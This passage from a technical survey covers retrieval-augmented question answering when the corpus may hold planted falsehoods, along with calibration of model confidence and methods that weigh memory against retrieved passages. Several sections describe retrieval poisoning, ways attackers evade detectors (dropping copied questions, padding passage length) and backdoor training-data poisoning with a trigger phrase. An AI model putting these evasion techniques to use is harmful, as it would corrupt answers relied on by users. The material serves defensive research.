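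On three question sets and five models, this method caught 97% to 99.9% of planted answers, with false-positive rates from 0.1% to 7%. Unlike the methods that rely on repetition, it worked about as well with one planted passage as with five. How much an alarm should raise the estimate still depends heavily on the false-positive rate. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, where the rate was 0.9%, an alarm would raise a 2% estimate of corruption to 69%, but with Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA, where it was 7%, only to 22%.

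These detection rates are high, but the comparison was easy. The detector only had to separate correct answers based on accurate passages from planted answers based on false ones. A real system also produces wrong answers from accurate passages and right answers despite false ones. The detector may partly be responding to wrong answers, or to the style of the planted text. If it is detecting conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge, it should work worst on facts the model never learned.

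The method requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model seldom provide, and planted answers to train on. The test used small, old models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. An alarm applies to the whole answer, so the system can reject the answer but cannot identify which passage to remove.

### How tests make detectors look better

The filter in the first table caught 81% of planted passages that included a copy of the question, but only 24% of otherwise identical passages without it. *PoisonedRAG*'s code puts the question in front of each false passage to raise its relevance score. In Kumar and Sahaym's corpus of about 24,000 documents, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages that lacked the question. An attacker can therefore leave it out and still have most of the passages retrieved, although fewer would be retrieved from a corpus of millions.

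A detector tested on planted passages that copy the question may be recognising only the copied text. To check, Kumar and Sahaym wrote a detector that does little more than look for the question's exact words. It caught every planted passage on Natural Questions, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. After they deleted the copied questions, it missed 88% of the planted passages.

They then surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight had definitely used false passages that contained the question. Five had used passages with a different giveaway, such as a repeated fragment or an unusual length, and two had used other kinds of text. The remaining six, including *RevPRAG*, did not give enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice, so it is impossible to work out how likely an alarm from those defences is to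 be correct.

The planted passages in the medical corpus could be identified by their length, because they were much shorter than the real abstracts. Kumar and Sahaym padded them with shuffled words to the length of ordinary documents. Their trained detector had caught all the short versions, but it missed 98.6% of the padded ones. Its AUROC was still 0.953, which most readers would take to mean the detector was excellent.

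Both figures can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose sound documents score 0.001 and planted ones 0.01. Every planted document scores higher than every sound one, so AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them. The detector had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so padding the planted documents lowered nearly all their scores below the threshold, though most still scored higher than the sound ones.

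A lower threshold can repair part of this damage. At one that flagged 5% of sound documents, the miss rate fell from 98.6% to 32%. But an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the attack. In a version padded with ordinary prose, a threshold based only on sound documents reduced the miss rate from 98% to 75%. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the copied question and the length difference, AUROC fell to 0.503, and no threshold could help. (The retriever returned only 18% of those documents, so most of that attack failed for another reason.)

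The study is small, with 40 test questions per corpus and one retriever. Kumar and Sahaym generated the false passages for three of the four corpora from templates, and rebuilt most of the defences themselves. The largest collapse was in their own detector, but a different type of model trained on the same features caught every padded document. They also propose judging a test set in advance by how often the question appears in the planted text and how unusual that text's length is. These two measures matched the overall pattern across corpora, but predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual comparisons.

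The result for the copied question is more reliable because the test used the original attackers' text and changed nothing else. When applying Bayes' rule, an operator is safer using the miss rate measured after removing such giveaways. Two detectors that react to the same giveaway should also count as one, since multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice.

### Setting the threshold by harm

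If a detector gives a probability p that a document is planted, the operator can choose the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let ρ be the harm of letting in a planted document divided by the harm of blocking a sound one. Blocking has the lower expected harm when pρ is greater than 1 − p, which means

p > 1 / (1 + ρ)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.09 if letting in a planted document is ten times worse than blocking a sound one. The break-even probability has the same form, with ρ equal to the loss from corrupted evidence divided by the gain from clean evidence. For Qwen, ρ is 53.2 / 16.9, or about 3.1, which gives a threshold of 0.24. For a single document ρ is often higher, because blocking one sound document does little harm if others contain the same fact.

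Kumar and Sahaym compared this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and with a version that also used each source's record. In 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and attack, all three made the same decision about every document. In two of the 12, ρ was 1, so the first two rules were identical. In the others, the copied question and similar giveaways had usually pushed the scores so close to 0 or 1 that none fell between the thresholds, and a test on such data can't show whether one threshold is better than another.

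The rule did help where scores were more spread out. On legal documents with padded poison, it cut the estimated harm by 38%, mostly by catching more planted documents, while the false-positive rate rose from 4% to 8%. The rule also assumes that a score of 0.09 means a 9% chance that the document was planted. Kumar and Sahaym's detector learned its probabilities from data in which 34% of the documents were planted, but the share ranged from 9% to 75% in use. An operator would have to correct the scores for the share they expect in their own system.

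### Screening documents before they enter the corpus

Catching false documents once, when someone adds them, would be simpler than checking every retrieved set, but Pathak and Sharma show why this fails against a coordinated attack on one question. Their ten planted passages took the top ten places for the target question, and a Qwen2.5 7B model then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets. A filter for documents with suspiciously broad relevance admitted all the passages because each was relevant to few other questions.

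They then trained a classifier on everything a filter could calculate from the vectors of a batch of new documents and a set of sample questions. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of legitimate uploads on equally obscure subjects, so it could barely tell the two apart. Both add a group of similar documents to a part of the corpus that few questions reach.

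A short proof generalises the result. For any filter that sees only this information,

share of attacks caught − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two kinds of batch. If attacks and legitimate uploads look the same, TV is close to zero, and any filter that catches a large share of attacks also blocks about as large a share of legitimate uploads.

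How close it is to zero in practice depends on what legitimate users upload. Pathak and Sharma made the hardest comparison batches by moving the vectors of real documents to obscure parts of the space. The same classifier separated attacks from ordinary uploads perfectly. A company whose staff rarely add documents on new subjects might therefore get more from screening than the 4.2% suggests. The proof also does not cover filters that check who submitted a document.

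Once people start asking questions, retrieval patterns help distinguish planted documents from genuine new ones. A genuine new set of documents comes up for many different questions, while planted ones come up almost only for the target's audience. A detector that combined this pattern with how recently the documents had arrived caught all the attacks on 300 target questions, with a false-positive rate of 1%. An alarm from this detector would raise a 2% estimate to about 67%, whereas an alarm from the screening classifier would raise it to 8%. Pathak and Sharma expect the detector to do worse when the target is a popular question, when the documents have been in the corpus for a long time, or when an attacker sends fake queries.

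### Falsehoods that leave no signal

Suppose a respected newspaper prints the wrong opening year for Tokyo Disneyland. The article is fluent, so its perplexity is normal. It is one article, so there is no cluster and no repeated phrase for TRACE to find. It contradicts another retrieved passage only if that passage gives a different year. Nobody uploaded it in a suspicious batch, and its source has a good record. It differs from a correct version by only one number, so a detector that uses only the text has to give both versions nearly the same score.

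Kumar and Sahaym's study excluded fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources. An attacker can imitate these by presenting a false claim as a routine update or correction, and the study did not test whether any detector can distinguish a planted update from a real one. Most of the detectors above rely on signs of an attacker's methods, such as copied questions or coordinated passages, which accidental errors don't have.

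A detector's result should therefore change only the part of π that comes from attacks. In the earlier example of a bank's phone number, the chance of retrieving planted content was 27% and the chance of an accidental error was 5%, so π was 31%. Suppose one passage decides the answer and Cheng and colleagues' filter raises no alarm. With the lower miss rate, the chance of an attack falls to 7% and the chance of an accidental error stays at 5%. That makes π 12%, which is below Qwen's threshold of 24%, so Qwen can use the passage. With the higher miss rate, π falls only to 27%, so Qwen should give its closed-book answer.

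## Judging how good the model's own answer is

Qwen3-32B's threshold of 24% is based on its average accuracy on exam questions, but the bank's phone number in the last example is much harder to recall than most exam facts. Suppose the model always answers correctly from accurate pages and incorrectly from false ones, so that c is 1 and d is 0. The break-even probability is then 1 − p. If Qwen has a 10% chance of recalling the number, the documents are the better choice until π reaches 0.90, but if it has a 95% chance, they are better only until π reaches 0.05. An operator therefore needs an estimate of p for each question as well as the average.

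### Measuring confidence on a single question

The estimate that takes the least compute uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the answer as worded. The main difficulty is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the model would write "1983" with probability 0.5 and "April 1983" with probability 0.3, it gives the year 1983 a total probability of 0.8, although neither wording gets more than 0.5. Many companies also don't give customers these probabilities. In a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer depends on the steps before it, so it can be close to 1 even when those steps were unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely on exam questions before it was trained as an assistant, and less closely afterwards.

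A second method uses only the model's answers. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten give 1983, the estimate is 0.8. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it measures only how consistent the model is. *EVADE* (2026), a system that answers questions about images, instead shows the model an enlarged part of the image and checks whether the answer stays the same, because repeated answers to the same input tend to agree even when they are wrong. For a text question, an operator could reword the question or reorder the options.

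Semantic entropy combines repeated sampling with a check on meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers so that two answers share a group if each implies the other. If P(g) is the share of the samples in group g, the entropy is

H = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about Tokyo Disneyland, of which eight mean 1983 and two mean 1979. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers, while grouping them by meaning gives 0.72 bits. If all ten meant the same year, the entropy by meaning would be 0. The method is designed to catch errors that vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues exclude from its scope errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text was wrong.

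The operator can also ask the model how confident it is. The reply is generated text, so answers it gives with "90%" confidence may not be right nine times in ten. Expressing confidence in words loses further detail. Pham Van and Tran turn confidence scores into phrases before passing them to another step, and use "I am confident" for every score of 0.8 or higher. In the phone number example, a p of 0.80 gives a break-even probability of 0.20 and a p of 0.99 gives 0.01, yet both would get the same phrase.

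Finally, a developer with access to the model's activations can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Training requires questions that the model has already answered and someone has marked. A probe needs one pass through the model instead of ten, but it is trained on particular subjects and may be less accurate on others. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the probabilities were less accurate there.

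### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. A useful score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 66% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.66 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers to trust.

A made-up, overconfident model answers 100 questions at three levels of confidence, with c at 1.00 and d at 0.30, close to Qwen's values.

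| Stated confidence | Questions | Answered correctly | π* from stated confidence | π* from actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 45 (75%) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.40 | 15 | 6 (40%) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If π is 0.20, the retrieved answer has an expected accuracy of 86%. On the first 60 questions, the model's stated confidence is 95%, so the system falls back on the model's own answers. Only 75% of those are right, so it loses about seven correct answers. The model is also sometimes overconfident on the other 40 questions, but the system still rightly uses the retrieved answers because both thresholds are above 0.20. Miscalibration matters only when π lies between the two thresholds.

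Such a table is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of questions. Here it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0, or 0.145. The table itself is more useful to an operator, because the system can use it to replace a stated confidence of 0.95 with the measured accuracy of 0.75. A reliable correction takes a fair number of marked questions. With 45 right out of 60, the true accuracy could be from about 64% to 86%, and at the upper end the model's answer is as good as the retrieved one. The marked questions also have to resemble the ones users ask.

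### Closed-book scores in late 2026

Benchmarks that test models without retrieval give a starting value for p. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

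Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, which implies that it got about 12% of questions wrong and declined or was only partly right on the remaining 9%. When it committed to an answer, it was therefore right about 87% of the time.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures above give a rate of a little over half. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest rate, 4%. If a model with that rate knew only half the answers, about 96% of the answers it gave would still be right, and the system could use its refusals to decide when not to fall back on the model's own knowledge. But a low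 rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

How readily a model guesses can change between versions. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed level. Anthropic describes the same change in another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. An operator who upgrades a model therefore has to measure its calibration again, even if the new version answers more questions correctly.

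Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% on the older version of AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI's launch page first listed Astra's rate as 4.2%, but OpenAI changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. The newer model has a lower rate in both sources, but neither rate can be assumed to hold for another set of questions.

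The prompt also affects measured accuracy. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short factual questions whose answers are things like dates, names and places. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% of the time. Haiku's accuracy therefore could not have been above 18%, even if it could have answered more questions correctly. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, which cut refusals from 15% on average to under 1% among the models it tested again. Someone measuring p should use the same prompt as the fallback. An instruction to guess shows how much the model can recall, but the measured p will be too high if the live system lets the model decline.

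Both benchmarks favour difficult questions. SimpleQA selected questions that were hard for GPT-4, and later filtering used newer models. Models will therefore probably do better on the everyday questions users ask, and their ranking may be more useful than their scores.

### Confident answers in the face of evidence

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested whether agreement between samples identifies the answers worth keeping. In their benchmark, PAVE, a model labels each claim true or false ten times without evidence, and counts as confident only if all ten verdicts match. PAVE then sorts the claims into four groups by whether the model was confident and whether it was right.

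The first two columns below come from the sizes of those groups, and the last from the claims on which the model's verdicts were split.

| Model | Claims with unanimous verdicts | Right when unanimous | Right when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 89% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 72% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 65% | 41% |
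| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 63% | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 54% | 34% |

Unanimous verdicts were more accurate than split ones for every model, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. But a system that treated ten matching verdicts as near certain would be badly overconfident. Phi-4's unanimous verdicts were barely more accurate than a coin toss. GPT-4o-mini was unanimous on almost every claim, so agreement did little to separate its good answers from its bad ones.

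The result also depends on how the operator samples. Sun and colleagues used a low randomness setting, which makes matching answers more likely. With Llama 3 8B, the share of split claims kept rising until about 20 runs and then levelled off, so ten runs miss some of the model's uncertainty. On GPT-4o-mini, token probabilities were close to 1 for unanimous claims and more spread out for split ones. The two methods therefore largely measure the same thing, so one can't be used to confirm the other.

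PAVE then gives the model evidence that contradicts its verdict. This evidence is false if the verdict was right and accurate if the verdict was wrong. The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts the model keeps, and the correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts it fixes.

| Model | Kept when right: unanimous | Kept when right: split | Corrected when wrong: unanimous | Corrected when wrong: split |
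|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 44% | 41% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 56% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 49% | 43% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 25% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 33% | 31% | 40% |

Confidence made all seven models harder to correct, though only slightly for Mistral-7B. Four models also kept their right verdicts more often when they had been unanimous, but Phi-4 showed no difference, and Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 8B kept theirs less often. Qwen3-32B's rates varied so much between runs that its result may be noise.

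Even the link between unanimous answers and resistance to correction may not hold for other tasks. Sun and colleagues also tested Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B on 3,000 health claims with more than two possible verdicts, such as "unproven". When their answers had been unanimous, both models were easier to correct, but they also gave up right answers more often. Llama fixed 74% of its unanimous errors and 55% of the others.

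For most of the models, a passage rewritten to reverse its meaning did more damage than one with only the names changed. GPT-4o's style may also have affected the results, since it wrote all the false evidence.

In the break-even formula, d can therefore change with confidence, as p does. DeepSeek-V3 resists false evidence much better when it is sure, so its d is higher on those questions. An operator with enough test questions should measure c and d separately for confident and unsure answers. Because a model's confidence doesn't reliably determine how it treats the evidence, a system designed to act on confidence needs an explicit rule outside the model.

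### Facts that changed after training

A model can be consistent and well calibrated on old questions but still wrong because the world has changed, and repeated sampling can't detect this. PAVE's second test uses true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, all later than the models' training text, and keeps only those that a model gets wrong without evidence. When sampled repeatedly, GPT-4o-mini gave unanimous verdicts on 86% of these errors and Phi-4 on 95%. Even Mistral-7B was unanimous on 33%, up from 6% on the older claims.

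Accurate evidence corrected 97% of Llama 3 8B's errors, but only about a quarter of Phi-4's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Llama's score doesn't show that it can judge evidence, because every claim in the test was true and a model that accepted every claim would score 100%. When the evidence was false, Llama kept only about three in ten of its right answers.

A model can answer a question about a recent event correctly without knowing about the event. GPT-4o-mini gave October 2023 as the end of its training data, then judged that a claim about Everton's last match at Goodison Park in May 2025 should be supported. It inferred this from the club's plans to move and the usual end of the season. Sun and colleagues left such lucky or well-reasoned guesses out of the test.

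The operator can adjust p separately for the age of the training text. Let s be the probability that the fact has stayed the same since training. If an old answer becomes wrong once the fact changes, the current p is the original p multiplied by s. Suppose the holder of a post changes every five years on average, at a constant rate, and the training text is 18 months old. Then s is e^(−1.5/5), or 0.74, and a p of 0.95 falls to 0.70. For the year a park opened, s stays close to 1. The system therefore needs to classify questions by how quickly their answers change, and it needs the date when its model's training text ends.

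### Private and obscure facts

If a fact appears only in a company's files, the model's closed-book answer is a guess and p is near 0, so the choice is between using the documents and declining to answer. The model's tendency to guess then matters more than its accuracy, because a model that gives a wrong answer half the time when it doesn't know could do the same on most private questions.

Obscure public facts are harder to identify because the model may have seen them a few times. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) asked models about people, places and works whose Wikipedia pages get different numbers of visits. The models did much worse on the less visited ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Newer models know far more, but page visits are still an extra clue that is easy to get. A confidence score of 0.9 may call for a different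 value of p for a famous park than for a village fair, and an operator can check this by calibrating popular and obscure subjects separately.

### Falsehoods learned in training

Someone who publishes false text before a developer collects training data may corrupt the closed-book answer itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, although the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. Many researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the text.

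The result does not show that 250 documents can change a model's answer to a factual question. The clean text gave no established meaning to the phrase that triggered the gibberish, so it did not train the model to respond differently. A false opening year for Tokyo Disneyland, however, would be contradicted by every page that gives the right one. The number of documents needed may therefore grow with the number of true statements, which would make obscure facts easier targets than famous ones. The experiment did not test this or include models as large as today's leading ones.

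If such an attack on a fact succeeded, probably none of the confidence measures would reveal it. The model would have learned the false answer in the same way as a true one, so it could give that answer in every sample with high token probabilities. A probe trained on ordinary errors might miss it too. Marked test questions would help only if they included the false fact, so an operator should write some about subjects an attacker would choose, such as payments and medicines.

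### When the model and the corpus agree

Agreement between the closed-book answer and a retrieved passage seems to make both more believable. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, and a question has three equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time, and both give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3). When they agree, the answer is right about 98% of the time.

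But the training text and the passage can contain the same widely copied error. Suppose this happens for one question in ten, and the model and the passage err independently on the rest. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, an answer they agree on is right only 87% of the time. If all their errors came from shared sources, that figure would be 80%, no better than either source alone. The earlier Bayesian example about the park's opening year also assumed independent errors.

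When a retrieved page agrees with the model's closed-book answer, the page's publication date affects how much that agreement is worth. A page published after the training text was collected can't have influenced the closed-book answer. If an attacker planted the page to change that answer, it should contradict the model, so a match is good evidence against a recent attack. It is much weaker evidence against an old error, because a new page may copy the same mistake from an older page, or even from a language model's output. A source that doesn't depend on the web, such as an official register or original records, is a better check.

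## Selecting or blending the closed-book and retrieved answers

A system can handle conflicts between the closed-book and retrieved answers by writing both and picking one, by mixing the model's probabilities with and without the retrieved passages while writing a single answer, or by using a model trained to disregard bad passages. Most of these methods judge each source by how confident it makes the model. That works fairly well against weak or irrelevant passages, but a convincing false passage also makes the model confident.

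### Picking one of two finished answers

In 2024, Wu, Wu and Zou created ClashEval, a set of questions that each come with an accurate document and altered ones, and proposed a simple rule for choosing between answers. The model answers once without the document and once from it, and the system keeps the answer whose tokens have the higher average probability. For example, if a model gives 1983 a probability of 80% as Tokyo Disneyland's opening year without a document, and gives 1979 a probability of 70% after reading one, the system keeps 1983.

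Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, point out that the two probabilities are not directly comparable, because closed-book probabilities are spread fairly evenly while those of document-based answers are skewed. A calibrated version of the rule therefore compares each probability's percentile among answers of the same type. If 80% is unusually high for a closed-book answer and 90% is ordinary for a document-based one, this version keeps the closed-book answer.

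Huang and colleagues use the term situated faithfulness for a model's ability to answer correctly whether the document is right or wrong. They score it by averaging the model's accuracy with true documents and with false ones. This average equals the expected accuracy when half the documents are false (π = 0.5), so the method with the best score may not be the best for a mostly sound corpus. The score can't exceed (1 + p)/2, where p is closed-book accuracy, because a false document doesn't help a model with a question it can't answer on its own.

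Researchers compared two kinds of procedure. In self-guided reasoning, the prompt warns the model that the document may be wrong. In the explicit version, the model writes a closed-book answer and a document-based one, lists the facts behind its own answer, checks the document against them and then chooses. In rule-based reasoning, the model writes the same two answers, but a fixed rule determines which one is used. For example, one rule keeps the closed-book answer if the model, when asked, says it is correct. Another keeps it if its probability is above a threshold.

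Self-guided reasoning worked better for stronger models, while rule-based reasoning worked better for Llama 3 8B. Compared with putting the document in the prompt, self-guided reasoning raised accuracy by up to 24 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o mini. Huang and colleagues then trained Llama on pairs of its own arguments, one for trusting the right source and one for trusting the wrong one, which raised its accuracy by 8.9 points on average.

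*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) retested both procedures on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using three question sets with sound passages and three with false ones. Explicit self-guided reasoning averaged 6% to 27%, below both the closed-book answers and the ordinary retrieved ones. Choosing the wrong one of two answers is unlikely to explain scores that low, so many outputs were probably not usable short answers.

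A rule-based version did better. When Qwen3-32B graded its own closed-book answer, accuracy with false passages rose from 17% to 64%, but accuracy with sound passages fell from 85% to 60%. Under the break-even formula, the rule is therefore worth using only if π is above about 0.34.

### TrustMargin's two tests

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, use more information from the same model. Their method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each finished answer under three different prompts. Let L be an answer's average log-probability per token, x the question, z the passages, y_C the closed-book answer and y_R the retrieved answer. The method calculates two margins:

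prior margin = L(y_R | x) − L(y_C | x)

binding margin = [L(y_R | x, z) − L(y_R | z)] − [L(y_C | x, z) − L(y_C | z)]

The prior margin compares the model's ratings of the retrieved and closed-book answers when it is given only the question. The margin is strongly negative if the model rates the retrieved answer as implausible without evidence.

The binding margin measures how much each answer gains when the question is added to the passages. A name that appears many times in the passages may get a high probability even without a question, and subtracting L(y | z) removes that effect. The system picks the retrieved answer if

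prior margin + 0.5 × binding margin > −1.5

Suppose the model gives the two possible opening years these probabilities, and each year is a single token.

| Prompt | 1983 (closed-book answer) | 1979 (retrieved answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 80% | 10% |
| Question and passages | 25% | 70% |
| Passages only | 10% | 20% |

The prior margin is ln(0.10/0.80), or −2.08. The binding margin is ln(0.70/0.20) − ln(0.25/0.10), or 0.34. Adding half the binding margin to the prior margin gives −2.08 + 0.17 = −1.91, which is below −1.5, so the system keeps 1983. If the model had been less sure at first, with 40% on 1983 and 20% on 1979, the total would be −0.52 and the system would switch to 1979.

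Xu and colleagues tested TrustMargin on two sets of complex questions with three small Llama models. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. For Llama 3.1 8B, the closed-book answers scored 37.3, the retrieved answers 36.3 and TrustMargin's selections 42.6. Always picking the better of the two answers would have scored about 11 to 13 points above the better single source, depending on the model. TrustMargin achieved 25% to 41% of that gain.

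It is less suited to planted falsehoods than these results suggest. Xu and colleagues tested bad retrieval by replacing passages with random ones unrelated to the question. A planted passage is written to answer the question, so it should raise the binding margin. Most of the protection would then have to come from the prior margin, which depends on what the model already knew.

Selection also takes longer than producing an ordinary retrieved answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, each question took 4.6 seconds instead of 1.0 because the system writes two answers and then scores both under every prompt. The method also requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to given answers.

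### Blending the two sources token by token

A system can instead combine the sources while it writes. At every token, it calculates the model's probabilities with and without the passages and mixes them. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that several published methods use versions of one formula:

new probability of y ∝ P(y | x)^(1 − w) × P(y | x, z)^w

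The weight w determines how much the system relies on the passages. A weight of 0 gives the closed-book answer, a weight of 1 gives the ordinary retrieved answer, and values in between mix the two. When w is above 1, the first exponent is negative, so the system moves away from the closed-book answer.

Context-aware decoding (Shi et al., 2024) uses a weight above 1. It was meant to correct models that ignored accurate documents, and it relies on the documents being right. The table shows how different weights change the probabilities in the Disneyland example.

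| Weight w | Preferred answer | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1983 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1983 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 1979 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 1979 | 63 to 1 |

The answer switches from the remembered year to the retrieved one at a weight of about 0.67. Suppose instead that the model had wrongly remembered 1979 and the passages correctly gave 1983, with the two years' probabilities swapped. A weight of 0.5 would then keep the wrong answer, and a weight of 1 would correct it. No fixed weight gets both cases right, and the two cases can't be told apart from the probabilities.

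Jiang and colleagues prove that whenever the two sources prefer different tokens, the output switches from the model's own token to the passage's at some weight between 0 and 1. Weights above 1 therefore don't help correct a wrong memory at that token, and they make a false passage harder to override. They can also make answers too long or too short. At a weight of 2, Llama 3 8B copied long stretches of the passage after giving the right answer, while Qwen2.5-7B stopped early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland".

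### Measuring correction and resistance separately

To measure this conflict, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench from 6,471 facts. Each model first answers three differently worded questions about a fact without any passages. The benchmark counts a fact as known if all three answers are right and unknown if all three are wrong, and leaves out the rest. It then tests 400 cases of each of three kinds:

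- correction, in which the model doesn't know the fact and the passage is right
- resistance, in which the model knows the fact and the passage is wrong
- agreement, in which the model knows the fact and the passage is right

As the weight rose from 0 to 0.75, Llama 3 8B's correction score rose from 2% to 71%, but its resistance score fell from 92% to 18%. At weights above 1, its resistance score was below 1%.

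Adaptive Regime Routing, proposed by Jiang and colleagues, changes the weight at every token. If the model's top token has a higher probability with the passages than without them, the weight is 1 + s, and otherwise it is 1 − s. Here s is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's token probabilities with and without the passages differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares this method with ordinary retrieved answers.

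| Model | Correction: ordinary → adaptive | Resistance: ordinary → adaptive | Agreement: ordinary → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% → 75.0% | 4.5% → 33.3% | 64.8% → 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3% → 88.0% | 5.3% → 22.5% | 82.8% → 82.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% → 84.3% | 1.8% → 17.0% | 93.8% → 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% → 85.8% | 1.0% → 15.8% | 86.0% → 88.3% |

Resistance improved for every model, though correction fell slightly for three of them. The resistance scores are still low, given that the answers to all the resistance questions were within the models' own knowledge. Llama 3 8B resisted 33% of the false passages, but would have answered 92% of the questions correctly without the passages.

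This can happen in the Disneyland example, where the top token has a probability of 80% without the passages and 70% with them. The method correctly leans towards memory as a result. The divergence is 0.30, which gives a weight of 0.70. Since the switch comes at 0.67, the system still answers 1979, by odds of 1.1 to 1. If the passages had raised the model's probability for 1979 to 95%, the method would have leaned towards them instead.

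The method can also lower accuracy when all the evidence is accurate. In this setting, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions from 60% to 48%, although it raised Llama 3 8B's from 32% to 36%.

### One setting for how far to rely on memory

CK-PLUG, by Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, lets the operator choose the balance and steps in only at tokens where it detects a conflict. The detector is the confidence gain:

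confidence gain = entropy without passages − entropy with passages

A negative gain means that the passages made the model less certain about the next token, which CK-PLUG treats as a sign of conflict. At those tokens, it gives each likely candidate the score

α log P(y | x) + (1 − α) log [P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)]

The reliance parameter α runs from 0 to 1, with higher values giving more weight to memory. Rearranging the score shows that CK-PLUG ranks the tokens in the same order as the earlier formula with w = (1 − α)/α. An α of 1 gives the closed-book ranking and 0.5 gives the ordinary retrieved one, which is why the models behaved almost normally at 0.5. In the Disneyland example, the system answers 1983 only if α is above about 0.6.

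*Parameters vs. Context* tested the setting on Natural Questions with altered passages. Among Llama 3 8B's answers that matched either its memory or the passage, the share that matched its memory rose from 10% to 72% as α went from 0 to 1. The conflict detector also helped keep the output usable. With it, 82% of the answers at an α of 0 contained either the memory answer or the passage's answer, compared with 54% when the method adjusted every token.

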